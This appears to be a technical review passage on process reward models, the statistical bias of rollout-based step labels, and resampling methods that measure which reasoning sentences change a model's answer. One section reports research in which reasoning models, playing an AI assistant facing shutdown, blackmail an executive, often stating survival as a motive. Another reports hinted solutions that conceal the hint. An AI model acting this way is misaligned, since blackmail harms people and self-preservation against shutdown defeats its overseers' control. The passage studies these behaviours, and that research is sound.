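*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) replaces binary search with a search guided by the model's uncertainty. For each step of a wrong solution, the method uses token probabilities to compute how uncertain the model was when writing it. It tests the steps in order, starting with the one where uncertainty rose most sharply, and stops at the first step from which rollouts succeed less often than rollouts from the problem alone. That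 step and all later ones are labeled wrong. Solutions with a right answer get no rollouts, and all their steps are labeled correct, even if some of them are wrong.

On 1,500 solutions, the method tested 52% fewer steps than EpicPRM's search and used 34% fewer rollouts and 40% fewer tokens. It used more rollouts per tested step, about 46 instead of 33, presumably because the tested steps often had low success rates and the method keeps sampling until enough rollouts succeed or it reaches a maximum. The resulting PRM did about as well as one trained on EpicPRM's labels, scoring 40.3 on ProcessBench compared with 40.7. In that benchmark, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and humans supplied the correct answers.

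Han and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a good guide to errors because their search needed only 1.3 to 1.5 tests per solution, but a random search can stop just as quickly, which weakens that evidence. If step 5 of 10 makes a solution unrecoverable, every prefix from step 5 onwards will fail the test, so trying steps 2 to 10 in random order would find a failing prefix in 1.4 tests on average. A search that stops quickly may not have found the first wrong step, and any wrong steps before its stopping point are labelled correct.

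Both methods also replace the plain success fraction K/N with one that weights each rollout by its log-perplexity, a measure of how improbable its tokens are under the completer. Sun, Du and colleagues present the weighting as a way to reduce the effect of chance. But it gives the most weight to the rollouts that the completer is least likely to generate, and the weighted fraction is not in general an unbiased estimate of step value.

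Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, the method in *From Static to Dynamic*, keeps a tree like OmegaPRM's but varies the number of rollouts per prefix from 6 to 32. It sorts the first six rollouts into three clusters by length and model confidence, and computes a confidence interval for the success rate in each cluster. It then adds rollouts in batches, which are larger when the least certain cluster is more uncertain. Sampling stops when the combined uncertainty is at most 0.1, when every cluster is precise enough, or when the total reaches 32. Over time, the search shifts from rarely visited prefixes to high-scoring ones.

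The clusters affect only when sampling stops, a smaller role than the description suggests. The algorithm can't sample a given type of rollout directly, so it samples from the prefix as usual and then assigns each rollout to the nearest cluster. The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its share of the rollouts, which gives exactly the overall success rate, K/N.

Prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 received 6.9 and those above 0.8 received 7.1. This makes statistical sense because 20 rollouts at a value of 0.5 and 7 at a value of 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11. The paper compares these numbers with a fixed 16 rollouts, which it attributes to OmegaPRM and *Math-Shepherd*, but both used eight. Compared with eight, the method uses about one-eighth fewer rollouts at the extremes and two and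 a half times as many in the middle, so it improves precision more than it saves computation.

It is unclear from the accuracy results whether the extra precision helps. According to the paper, the training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, which were also used for testing. Unless that description is wrong, the scores on those two benchmarks are weak evidence. On OlympiadBench, in Best-of-4 with solutions from Llama-3.2-3B, the new PRM scored 13.9% and a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 12.3%. With tree search, the scores were 14.7% and 14.6%.

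The same idea can save computation when a PRM chooses among solutions. Li and colleagues use a PRM that estimates the reliability of its own scores. They start with a few solutions and stop when the best one's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, they take a strong alternative, cut it before a doubtful step and sample new continuations. This used up to a third fewer tokens than a fixed Best-of-16, with better accuracy. But the candidates are no longer independent draws from the policy, so the share that reach a given answer no longer estimates how often the policy would give it.

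### What the counts say about the policy

A developer diagnosing a policy cannot use averages over a finished OmegaPRM search tree to find out how often the policy makes mistakes or how its chance of success changes over a solution, because every prefix beyond the root comes from a failed attempt. Suppose the policy solves a problem in six of eight attempts. OmegaPRM searches the two failures and adds prefixes from them, then adds prefixes from failed continuations of those prefixes. The six successful solutions contribute to MC(s) at the root but add no prefixes.

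OmegaPRM draws a fixed eight rollouts after deciding to test a prefix, so its estimate for that prefix, MC(s), is noisy but unbiased. The Go-playing searches it derives from also pass results from later positions back up the tree. OmegaPRM omits this step, which would make the estimates for earlier prefixes depend on which continuations the search explored.

Bias returns when prefixes are selected for their high estimates. If ten prefixes all have a true value of 0.5, the highest of their ten estimates averages 0.76 with eight rollouts each. Statisticians have studied this problem in multi-armed bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses which of several unknown distributions to sample. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing a distribution for its high average, or stopping when the average looks high, biases that average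 upward. Sampling more from whichever distribution looks good has the opposite effect. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a distribution whose first samples are too high gets sampled more, which brings its average back down, while one whose first samples are too low gets sampled less, so its average tends to stay low.

Stopping rules matter most when they are simplest. A hard label needs only one success, so a labeller could save computation by stopping there. The label would be unaffected, but the success fraction would not. If the first success comes on the nth rollout, the fraction is 1/n, and its average is

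$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\right] = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.2 this is 0.40, twice the true value. Giving up after eight failures and recording zero only lowers it to 0.39.

None of the schemes covered so far stops at the first successful rollout. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes PRMs built on the Qwen models, also uses a fixed number of rollouts.

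| Scheme | Rollouts per tested prefix | When sampling stops |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 8 | Fixed count |
| MiPS | 8 or 32 | Fixed count |
| OmegaPRM | 8 | Fixed count |
| Qwen PRMs | 8 | Fixed count |
| VisualPRM400K | 16 | Fixed count |
| EpicPRM | 16 to 72 | At least 10 successes, or the maximum |
| Han and colleagues | Varies | Enough successes, or a maximum |
| Adaptive Monte Carlo Search | 6 to 32 | Low uncertainty, or the maximum |

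Waiting for ten successes biases the estimate only slightly. If the true value is 0.2 and rollouts are run one at a time, the fraction of successes averages about 0.22. Adaptive Monte Carlo Search biases estimates towards 0 and 1, where they look most trustworthy, because six identical results look certain and can end the sampling early. As a simplified version of its rule, suppose sampling stops after six rollouts if they all agree and otherwise continues to 20. A prefix with a true value of 0.2 fails six times in a row 26% of the time, and its estimate averages 0.16. The estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.8 averages 0.84.

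Some of these biases can be corrected exactly. For r ≥ 2, an unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1) if sampling stops at the rth success, on the nth rollout, and the fraction of rollouts that succeeded if sampling reaches the maximum first. For r = 1, the only unbiased estimate is whether the first rollout succeeded, so later rollouts don't improve the estimate. In training, weighting each step's loss by its number of rollouts removes the bias for a group of steps with the same value, because total successes divided by total rollouts converges to p. The count-based loss that Li and colleagues use has the same property.

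More complicated rules have no such simple formula. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that precise results on the size of the bias are still largely missing, even for widely used bandit algorithms. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the average converges to the true value as samples accumulate, but a guarantee about large samples is little help with 8 or 32 rollouts.

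For diagnosis, the simpler remedy is to collect new data. A fixed number of fresh rollouts from a chosen prefix gives an unbiased estimate of its value, regardless of how the search selected it. To describe the policy as a whole, the developer also has to sample new solutions from the policy, pick steps from them at random and roll out from those steps. The developer can still use the tree to decide which prefixes to examine more closely.

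## Resampling to find which steps change the answer

Diagnostic resampling compares the answers a model reaches when a sentence is kept with those it reaches when the sentence is replaced with a different one. Unlike step labelling, it needs no answer key, because it measures any change in the answer, even from one wrong answer to another.

### Forcing an early answer

An older method, which takes much less compute, is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and have it answer immediately, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Bogdan and colleagues tried a version of this before turning to full rollouts. After each sentence of a solution, they appended the opening words of a final answer, had the model finish the line 100 times, using only a few tokens each time, and measured how much the answers had shifted since the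 previous sentence.

By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most, but forced answering would tend to favour them even if they had no influence on how the solution continued. In the pencil problem, suppose the model has just written "find the total, then subtract 17". A forced answer at this point may be little better than a guess, because the model hasn't calculated anything yet. Once it has written "60 − 17 = 43", it will answer 43 nearly every time. Forced answering therefore credits the calculation, although the model was going to do it anyway once it had the plan.

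In a real example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gives 419,430 and then 19 bits. In full rollouts, the success rate falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Forced answering doesn't show the jump, because at sentence 13 the model hasn't yet done any of the conversion.

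### Counterfactual importance

For each sentence S in a solution, Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 full rollouts from the prefix that ends with S and 100 from the prefix that ends just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence T in place of S and continues to an answer. T often just rephrases S, and such rollouts don't show what would happen without S, so the researchers kept only those in which T had a different meaning.

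To judge meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. They counted T as different if its cosine similarity to S was below 0.8, the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data. The counterfactual importance of S is then

$$I(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, Q\big) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

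where P(a) is the share of the remaining replacement rollouts that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share among the rollouts that keep S. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Bogdan and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2025 and have revised it since, and this definition is from an earlier version than the latest.

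As an invented example, suppose 75% of rollouts that keep a planning sentence in the pencil problem reach 43 and 25% reach 47. When the model instead writes a sentence with a different meaning, 45% reach 43 and 55% reach 47. The importance of the original sentence is then 0.45 ln(0.45/0.75) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.25), or about 0.20 nats.

The filter makes a large difference to the score. If half of all replacements repeat the plan and lead to the same answers as before, 60% of the unfiltered replacements reach 43, and the score drops to 0.05. More generally, if a fraction q of the replacements act just like the original, the unfiltered score is at most 1 − q times the filtered one. Both results point against Bogdan and colleagues' suggestion that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences the model usually repeats.

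### Which sentences scored highest

The main experiment used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write long reasoning before answering. Individual sentences can have little effect on the outcome when the model always or never solves a problem, so Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked ten difficult ones that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each, they took one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, for 20 in total. They left out sentences written after the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts giving the same one.

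GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"), had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts or calculations. Calculations were the largest category, at 33% of sentences, while planning made up 16% and uncertainty 14%. The pattern held when Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though they used the same ten problems.

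That finding may not hold for other kinds of problem. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applies a thought-anchor analysis to problems whose premises contradict real-world facts. Recalled facts and expressions of uncertainty had the most influence on these problems. When the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation had the most influence instead. The kinds of sentence that matter can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

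Bogdan and colleagues also measured a sentence's effect on a later sentence, as the change in the probability that a close match to the later sentence appears. A sentence can strongly affect what the model writes next without helping it find an error. In one solution, the model has to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It finds 187 fours, one too few, and subtracts 98 eights to get 89 instead of 90. Then it writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32 each, but the solution still ended in a wrong answer.

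### The cost

At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average solution of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts. Each sentence needs two sets, one that keeps it and one that replaces it, but neighbouring sentences can share a set. For example, rollouts that start just after sentence 5 keep sentence 5 and replace sentence 6. Without sharing, the total would be twice as large.

An average solution is about 4,200 tokens long, and a rollout from a typical point generates about half that many. Resampling one solution therefore takes roughly 30 million tokens, and resampling all 20 takes about 600 million. Labelling a 7.8-step solution with 8 rollouts per step, as in the MATH dataset described earlier, takes about 62 rollouts, so the diagnostic uses over 200 times as many rollouts per solution.

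Sharing rollouts also links the errors in the estimated effects of neighbouring sentences. If the shared set contains unusually many right answers by chance, sentence 5 will look helpful and sentence 6 will look harmful. A spike in one direction followed immediately by one in the other could therefore come from chance variation in a single batch.

### Chance and the similarity cut-off

Success rates estimated from a fixed number of rollouts are right on average, but KL divergences are not. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and since the divergence can't be negative, every mismatch pushes the estimate up. When a sentence has no effect at all, the average estimate is approximately

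$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where k is the number of possible answers and n and m are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. With five equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, this is 0.04 nats. In a solution of 144 sentences, none of which has any effect, the highest score would typically be about 0.15. Someone who looks only at the top-scoring sentence could easily mistake it for a turning point.

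The filter makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer rollouts in the replacement set. If only ten remain, the average score with no true effect rises above 0.2 nats, as high as the score for the 30-point shift in the pencil example. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements, but they attribute this to high variance. More rollouts would reduce both variance and bias, while averaging over many sentences reduces only variance.

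This bias probably doesn't explain why planning scored above calculation. The model's replacements for calculations usually had the same meaning as the original, so fewer of them passed the filter, and the bias should have inflated the scores for calculations more. But the bias is also larger while many answers are still possible, which could inflate the scores of sentences that tend to come early.

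A developer can check for the bias by pooling the answers from both sets, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputing the divergence. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. The formula also gives infinity if an answer appears after a replacement but never after the original sentence. To avoid this, the developer must add a small amount to the empty counts, and the score then depends on that amount.

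The similarity cut-off is harder to deal with. Because it is the median, half of all replacements count as different, whether or not half really are. It probably also biases the results against calculation steps. An embedding model would very likely rate "5 boxes hold 60 pencils" and "5 boxes hold 50 pencils" as nearly identical because they differ by one digit, so the filter would discard exactly the replacements that show the effect of an arithmetic error. The remaining replacements would be those in which the model did something other than calculate, and it may well have done the same calculation a sentence later. This may explain some of the gap between planning and calculation.

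### Removing an idea from the whole solution

A model can also restate the content of a sentence after the experimenter removes it, as it probably would with the multiplication in the pencil problem. Counterfactual importance would then be near zero even for a sentence whose content the model needs. Macar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how persistently ideas return, which they called resilience.

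Their procedure removes the sentence, samples a new continuation, and finds the sentence in it most similar to the original. If the similarity is above the cut-off, the procedure counts the idea as having returned and resamples from there. It repeats this until the idea does not return or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea returned.

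Macar and colleagues then defined a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++. It is also a KL divergence, but its replacement set contains only rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the removed one. It measures the effect of leaving an idea out of the rest of the solution, whereas the original measures the effect of not writing it at one particular point. The two measures can therefore give different values for the same sentence without either being wrong. Scores also aren't comparable across the two papers, because Macar and colleagues used a different embedding model with its own median.

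The stricter measure also has a weakness, because the ideas that appear later in a solution depend partly on how the solution is going. Rollouts in which the model never plans a threat are unlikely to end in one, whatever the effect of any particular planning sentence. Some of the importance the measure assigns to planning sentences therefore comes from how it selects rollouts.

### Do stated motives drive the decision?

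Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a fictional company's email. It learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm. Models in this scenario sometimes blackmail Kyle, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival." The experiment tests whether such statements affect the decision.

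Macar and colleagues collected 20 solutions that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model classified each rollout's outcome. All kinds of sentence had roughly similar importance by the original measure. By the stricter measure, planning sentences scored relatively high, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and inserting them at various points in the reasoning hardly changed the blackmail rate.

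If the model is equally likely to blackmail or not, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about two to four percentage points. But these values are lower than chance would normally produce. With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect scores about 0.01 on average, unless nearly every rollout ends the same way. Pooling the rollouts of many sentences before computing the divergence could explain the low values, as could some ways of smoothing the counts. The ranking of the categories is therefore easier to interpret than the numbers.

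Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalisations after the fact, not causes. They call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because their method looks only at text and not at the model's internal workings. The experiment is good evidence that writing "My primary goal is survival" makes little difference to the decision, but much weaker evidence about whether a concern for survival does. Deleting the sentence leaves every email about the shutdown in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could come straight from the prompt and influence the decision without the model ever writing it down.

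### Small effects that add up

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that many small influences can add up to a large one. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each one they chose a solution that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For every possible cut-off point in that solution, they copied the text before it into a prompt with no hint and ran 100 rollouts.

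The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the solution was copied. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted solutions. Searching such a solution for the most important sentence would find little, even though the reasoning as a whole was biased toward the hinted answer.

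Detecting small effects requires spreading the same computing budget across many sentences instead of running many rollouts from each. When Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, they generated 500 solutions for each version of a résumé and ran only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster. One rollout gives almost no information about a particular sentence, but averaging over hundreds of similar sentences can reveal a shift of a few points. Because the decision is yes or no, they could use the difference in rates instead of a KL divergence. The difference shows the direction of the effect and has no upward bias.

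Even so, only some of the effects look reliable. A reminder that the decision is only about an interview raised the "yes" rate for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the rate by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 for another. That sentence carries almost no information, so effects of two or three points for a single résumé may be noise.

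### Handwritten edits and resampled ones

An experimenter can also write the replacement step instead of letting the model choose it. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing into the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

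Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues think a model treats text it wouldn't have written as mistaken or irrelevant, and so ignores or overwrites it.

They also compared the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table shows what percentage of insertions had no effect and what percentage changed the plan, and includes results from a similar test on MATH problems.

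| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | MATH: no effect | MATH: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |

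In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. In mathematics, handwritten sentences did better on both measures, although resampled sentences had a higher average score on a separate 0-to-5 scale of local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which responds to the specific idea before it. Part of the advantage of resampling may therefore come from the sentences being more relevant, rather than from their wording being what the model is likely to generate.

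The same issue arises when one model completes another's solutions to produce training labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The completer continues from steps it might never have written. If it ignores or corrects them more readily than the policy that wrote them would, its rollouts will understate how much those steps influenced the policy. A developer who wants to know which steps changed the policy's answer therefore has to run the rollouts with the policy itself, even if a different model supplied the labels.

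## How a step's label differs from its effect on the answer

A soft label estimates the chance of success after a step is written. The step's effect is the difference between that chance and a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline. The step advantage uses the chance of success from the prefix just before the step, from which the model may still write the same step. Counterfactual importance uses the chance of success from prefixes in which the model wrote a different step. The two results can be far apart, but a short formula relates them.

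### Advantage and contrast

Suppose the policy is also the completer, and that from a given prefix it writes a step with a certain meaning with probability q. Let V(step) be the value after that step, and V(alternatives) the average value after steps with other meanings. Averaging over the possible next steps, as before, gives

$$V(\text{before}) = q\,V(\text{step}) + (1-q)\,V(\text{alternatives})$$

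Subtracting both sides from V(step) gives

$$V(\text{step}) - V(\text{before}) = (1-q)\,\big[V(\text{step}) - V(\text{alternatives})\big]$$

The left side is the step advantage and the bracket is the contrast with alternatives. The advantage is therefore the contrast multiplied by the chance that the model would have written something else. (This treats all paraphrases of a step as having the same value.)

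In a hypothetical case, a model writes a certain plan 90% of the time. It succeeds in 80% of rollouts with the plan and 20% of those without it, a contrast of 0.60. The value before the plan is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the plan's advantage is only 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. Anyone ranking steps by advantage would probably skip the plan, although the model rarely succeeds without it.

The same gap appears in KL divergence. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the plan's counterfactual importance is 0.83 nats, but the score is only 0.01 without the filter that keeps only resampled steps with a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues call the unfiltered score "resampling importance". It corresponds to the advantage, while counterfactual importance corresponds to the contrast.

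Only about 10 of every 100 resamples from before the plan would contain a real alternative. Bogdan and colleagues consider the measure unreliable with fewer than ten alternatives, which would happen in 45% of cases. Even so, the contrast is easier to detect than the advantage. With 100 rollouts on each side, the contrast of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13. Subtracting the two success rates gives an advantage of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.06, because most rollouts in both batches follow the same plan and contribute only noise. Multiplying the estimated contrast by the observed share of alternatives estimates the advantage more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.02.

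A PRM's training data could also be used for diagnosis if the developer saved the full text of the rollouts, because rollouts from the prefix before a step may contain alternatives to that step. But if each rollout repeats the original step with probability q = 0.9, there is a 43% chance that none of eight rollouts contains an alternative.

### Three cases where the measures disagree

The table adds three more invented cases. The KL column gives counterfactual importance in nats, and the last column gives the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 from eight rollouts.

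| Step | q | V(before) | V(step) | V(alternatives) | Advantage | Contrast | KL | Hard label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual plan | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.06 | +0.60 | 0.83 | >0.99 |
| Routine step | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | >0.99 |
| One wrong answer to another | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Harmful step | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.49 | −0.70 | 1.36 | 0.57 |

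A routine step late in a problem that the model has effectively solved gets a high label because of the steps before it. An example is writing "60 − 17 = 43" in the pencil problem after setting up the subtraction. The value after any step equals the problem's value before the first step plus the advantages of all the steps so far, so a late step's label includes credit for the earlier steps.

Routine steps seem to be common. *VinePPO* (2024), which describes a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of partial solutions with rollouts from the policy itself, reports that most steps have little or no advantage over the preceding step. Some of these steps may still be important, because an essential step can have near-zero advantage if the policy almost always writes it. Distinguishing such a step from one that changes nothing requires comparing it with alternative steps.

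In the third case, the step changes which wrong answer the model prefers. When the model writes a different step, 30% of rollouts reach the correct answer of 43, 60% reach 47 and 10% reach 53. With the step in place, 30% still reach 43, but 10% reach 47 and 60% reach 53. The divergence is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.1 ln(1/6), or about 0.90 nats, and both differences in success rate are zero. No label based on success can reflect this change, however many rollouts it uses. The change could matter a great deal to an auditor, for instance if a misleading hint has replaced the model's usual wrong answer with the hint's.

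The harmful step might be a decision to round 12 pencils per box to 10. The policy does this 30% of the time and then recovers in only 10% of rollouts. The step has the highest KL score in the table, which shows that it matters but not whether it helps or hurts. The advantage and the contrast both show that it hurts. The hard label is still more likely to be 1 than 0.

### Training on the policy's own advantage

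Some training methods use the change in success rate across a step instead of the success rate itself, which brings them closer to the diagnostic. They still measure only success, so they would all miss a step that changes one wrong answer to another.

*VinePPO* generates rollouts with the policy being trained. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes VinePPO's step advantage as the average reward of K rollouts started after the step minus the average reward of K rollouts started before it, and uses K = 3. If the true success rate is 0.5 both before and after the step, this difference has a standard error of 0.41.

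*VinePPO* reports consistently better results on mathematical reasoning than PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a separate network to predict values. The paper also reports that this network ranked candidate next steps barely better than chance, so better value estimates are a plausible source of the gain.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a solution, warns that a rollout estimate of a step's value is not necessarily the effect of an intervention. One reason is that a rollout usually starts by feeding the prefix back to the model as text, which may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state when it first wrote it. The survey recommends measuring how much results vary between identical repeats, so that readers can compare a claimed effect with that variation.

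### Progress measured by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. They use beam search, in which a model extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best, to show the problem with ranking steps by value, the chance of success after the step. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. The harmful step still has the higher value because it started from a better prefix, so the search keeps it and drops the helpful one.

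They measure progress with a second policy, the prover, which takes the place of the completer. The base policy is the one they want to improve. Each step's score is

$$V_{\text{base}}(\text{step}) + \alpha\,\big[V_{\text{prover}}(\text{step}) - V_{\text{prover}}(\text{before})\big]$$

where α sets the weight on progress. If the base policy is its own prover, this simplifies to (1 + α)V(step) − αV(before). In reinforcement learning, a term that depends only on the prefix before the step doesn't affect the expected update. What remains is the update from outcome rewards, multiplied by 1 + α, which a higher learning rate could also provide. This argument assumes exact values, so it doesn't rule out *VinePPO*'s gains from estimating them better.

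The choice of prover also changes how advantage relates to contrast, because q is now the probability that the prover would write the step. If the base policy writes a step 90% of the time but the prover writes it only 10% of the time, the prover's advantage is nine-tenths of its contrast. Progress under a separate prover can therefore reveal the effect of a habitual step that is hard to see in the policy's own advantages. But it measures the step's effect on the prover's success, so it can't establish what caused the base policy's answer.

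A prover that is too strong or too weak gives progress near zero at every step, because it solves the problem from every prefix or from none. Setlur and colleagues got worse results when they used the values themselves as rewards instead of progress. With values from strong provers, the trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it.

Their usual prover was a Best-of-K version of the base policy, which samples K solutions and succeeds if any of them is right. If the base policy succeeds with probability V, this prover succeeds with probability

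$$1 - (1-V)^K$$

A hard label from N rollouts has the same chance of being 1 as a Best-of-N prover has of succeeding, so each label is equivalent to one yes-or-no trial of that prover. Under Best-of-4, a rise in the base policy's success rate from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the prover's success rate by 0.29, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 raises it by less than 0.01. The same progress by the policy therefore produces a much larger change in the prover's success rate on prefixes that are hard for the policy than on easy ones, where the rate barely changes.

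For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the success rates. They calculated the Best-of-4 values from the formula, so they did not have to run rollouts from the prover. With 20 rollouts per prefix, the difference between two estimated success rates has a standard error of 0.16 when both rates are 0.5, but the final scores come from the trained model, which averages over many similar prefixes.

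On MATH, beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than choosing among whole solutions with an ORM, using Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The saving in computation is less clear. Setlur and colleagues give 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract of the 2025 conference version, but ten times for the two smaller models and five for the largest in the results section of the preprint. The combined score was also eight times as efficient as beam search with the base policy's values alone, which is the most relevant comparison here because it tests what progress adds.

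With the 2-billion-parameter policy, Best-of-4 was a better prover than Best-of-2 or Best-of-32. When the three models were used as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter policy improved most with the 9-billion-parameter prover. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by over 7% compared with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about one-sixth as many samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies in that experiment. A useful prover evidently has to respond differently to good and bad steps, which a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily do.

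### Critical steps in agent training

*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar difference to choose which steps a model should imitate. The models are agents that act in environments such as text games and online shops, and a step is a short passage of reasoning and the action that follows. In the main method, GPT-4o reads an expert's run through a task and marks up to 30% of the steps as critical, without using rollouts. The agent then trains only on those steps.

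The resulting agent averaged 65.9 on the ten kinds of task used in training, compared with 60.5 for one trained on every step and 59.9 for one trained on a random 30%. It averaged 38.4 on four new kinds of task, hardly better than the 38.0 for the agent trained on random steps. Selecting critical steps therefore seems to help with familiar tasks, but most of the benefit on new ones may come from training on fewer steps.

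To check GPT-4o's choices, Chen and colleagues also selected steps with rollouts. After each expert action, an agent took over and finished the task five times. The average reward was the action's estimated value, and a step counted as critical if this value rose by more than 0.1 from the previous step. An appendix instead defines the value as a discounted sum of these estimates over all remaining steps, but that sum would fall towards the end of a successful run because fewer steps remained. The definition in the main text fits the results better.

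The threshold of 0.1 is far below the sampling error. At a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.32 with five rollouts each and 0.25 with eight. If the reward is only success or failure, each success in five rollouts adds 0.2 to the estimate, so a step passes if the rollouts after it have just one more success than those before it. A step with no effect would pass 38% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the threshold would take 200 rollouts per prefix.

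Chen and colleagues estimate that 2,000 runs averaging 25 steps would require at least 650,000 model calls, which matches one rollout per step. With 200 rollouts per step, the total would be about 130 million calls.

Most estimates were reportedly 0 early in a run and 1 later on, so the rollouts identified only a few critical steps. Estimates of 0 or 1 from five rollouts are still uncertain, because a prefix with a true value of 0.1 fails all five 59% of the time.

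Agents trained on the two selections scored almost the same. On BabyAI, a grid-world game, they scored 78.9 with GPT-4o's steps and 78.6 with the rollout steps. On a weather-information task, both scored 60, but that test has only 20 questions, so each question is worth five points. Both selections were usable for training, but they may have contained different steps.

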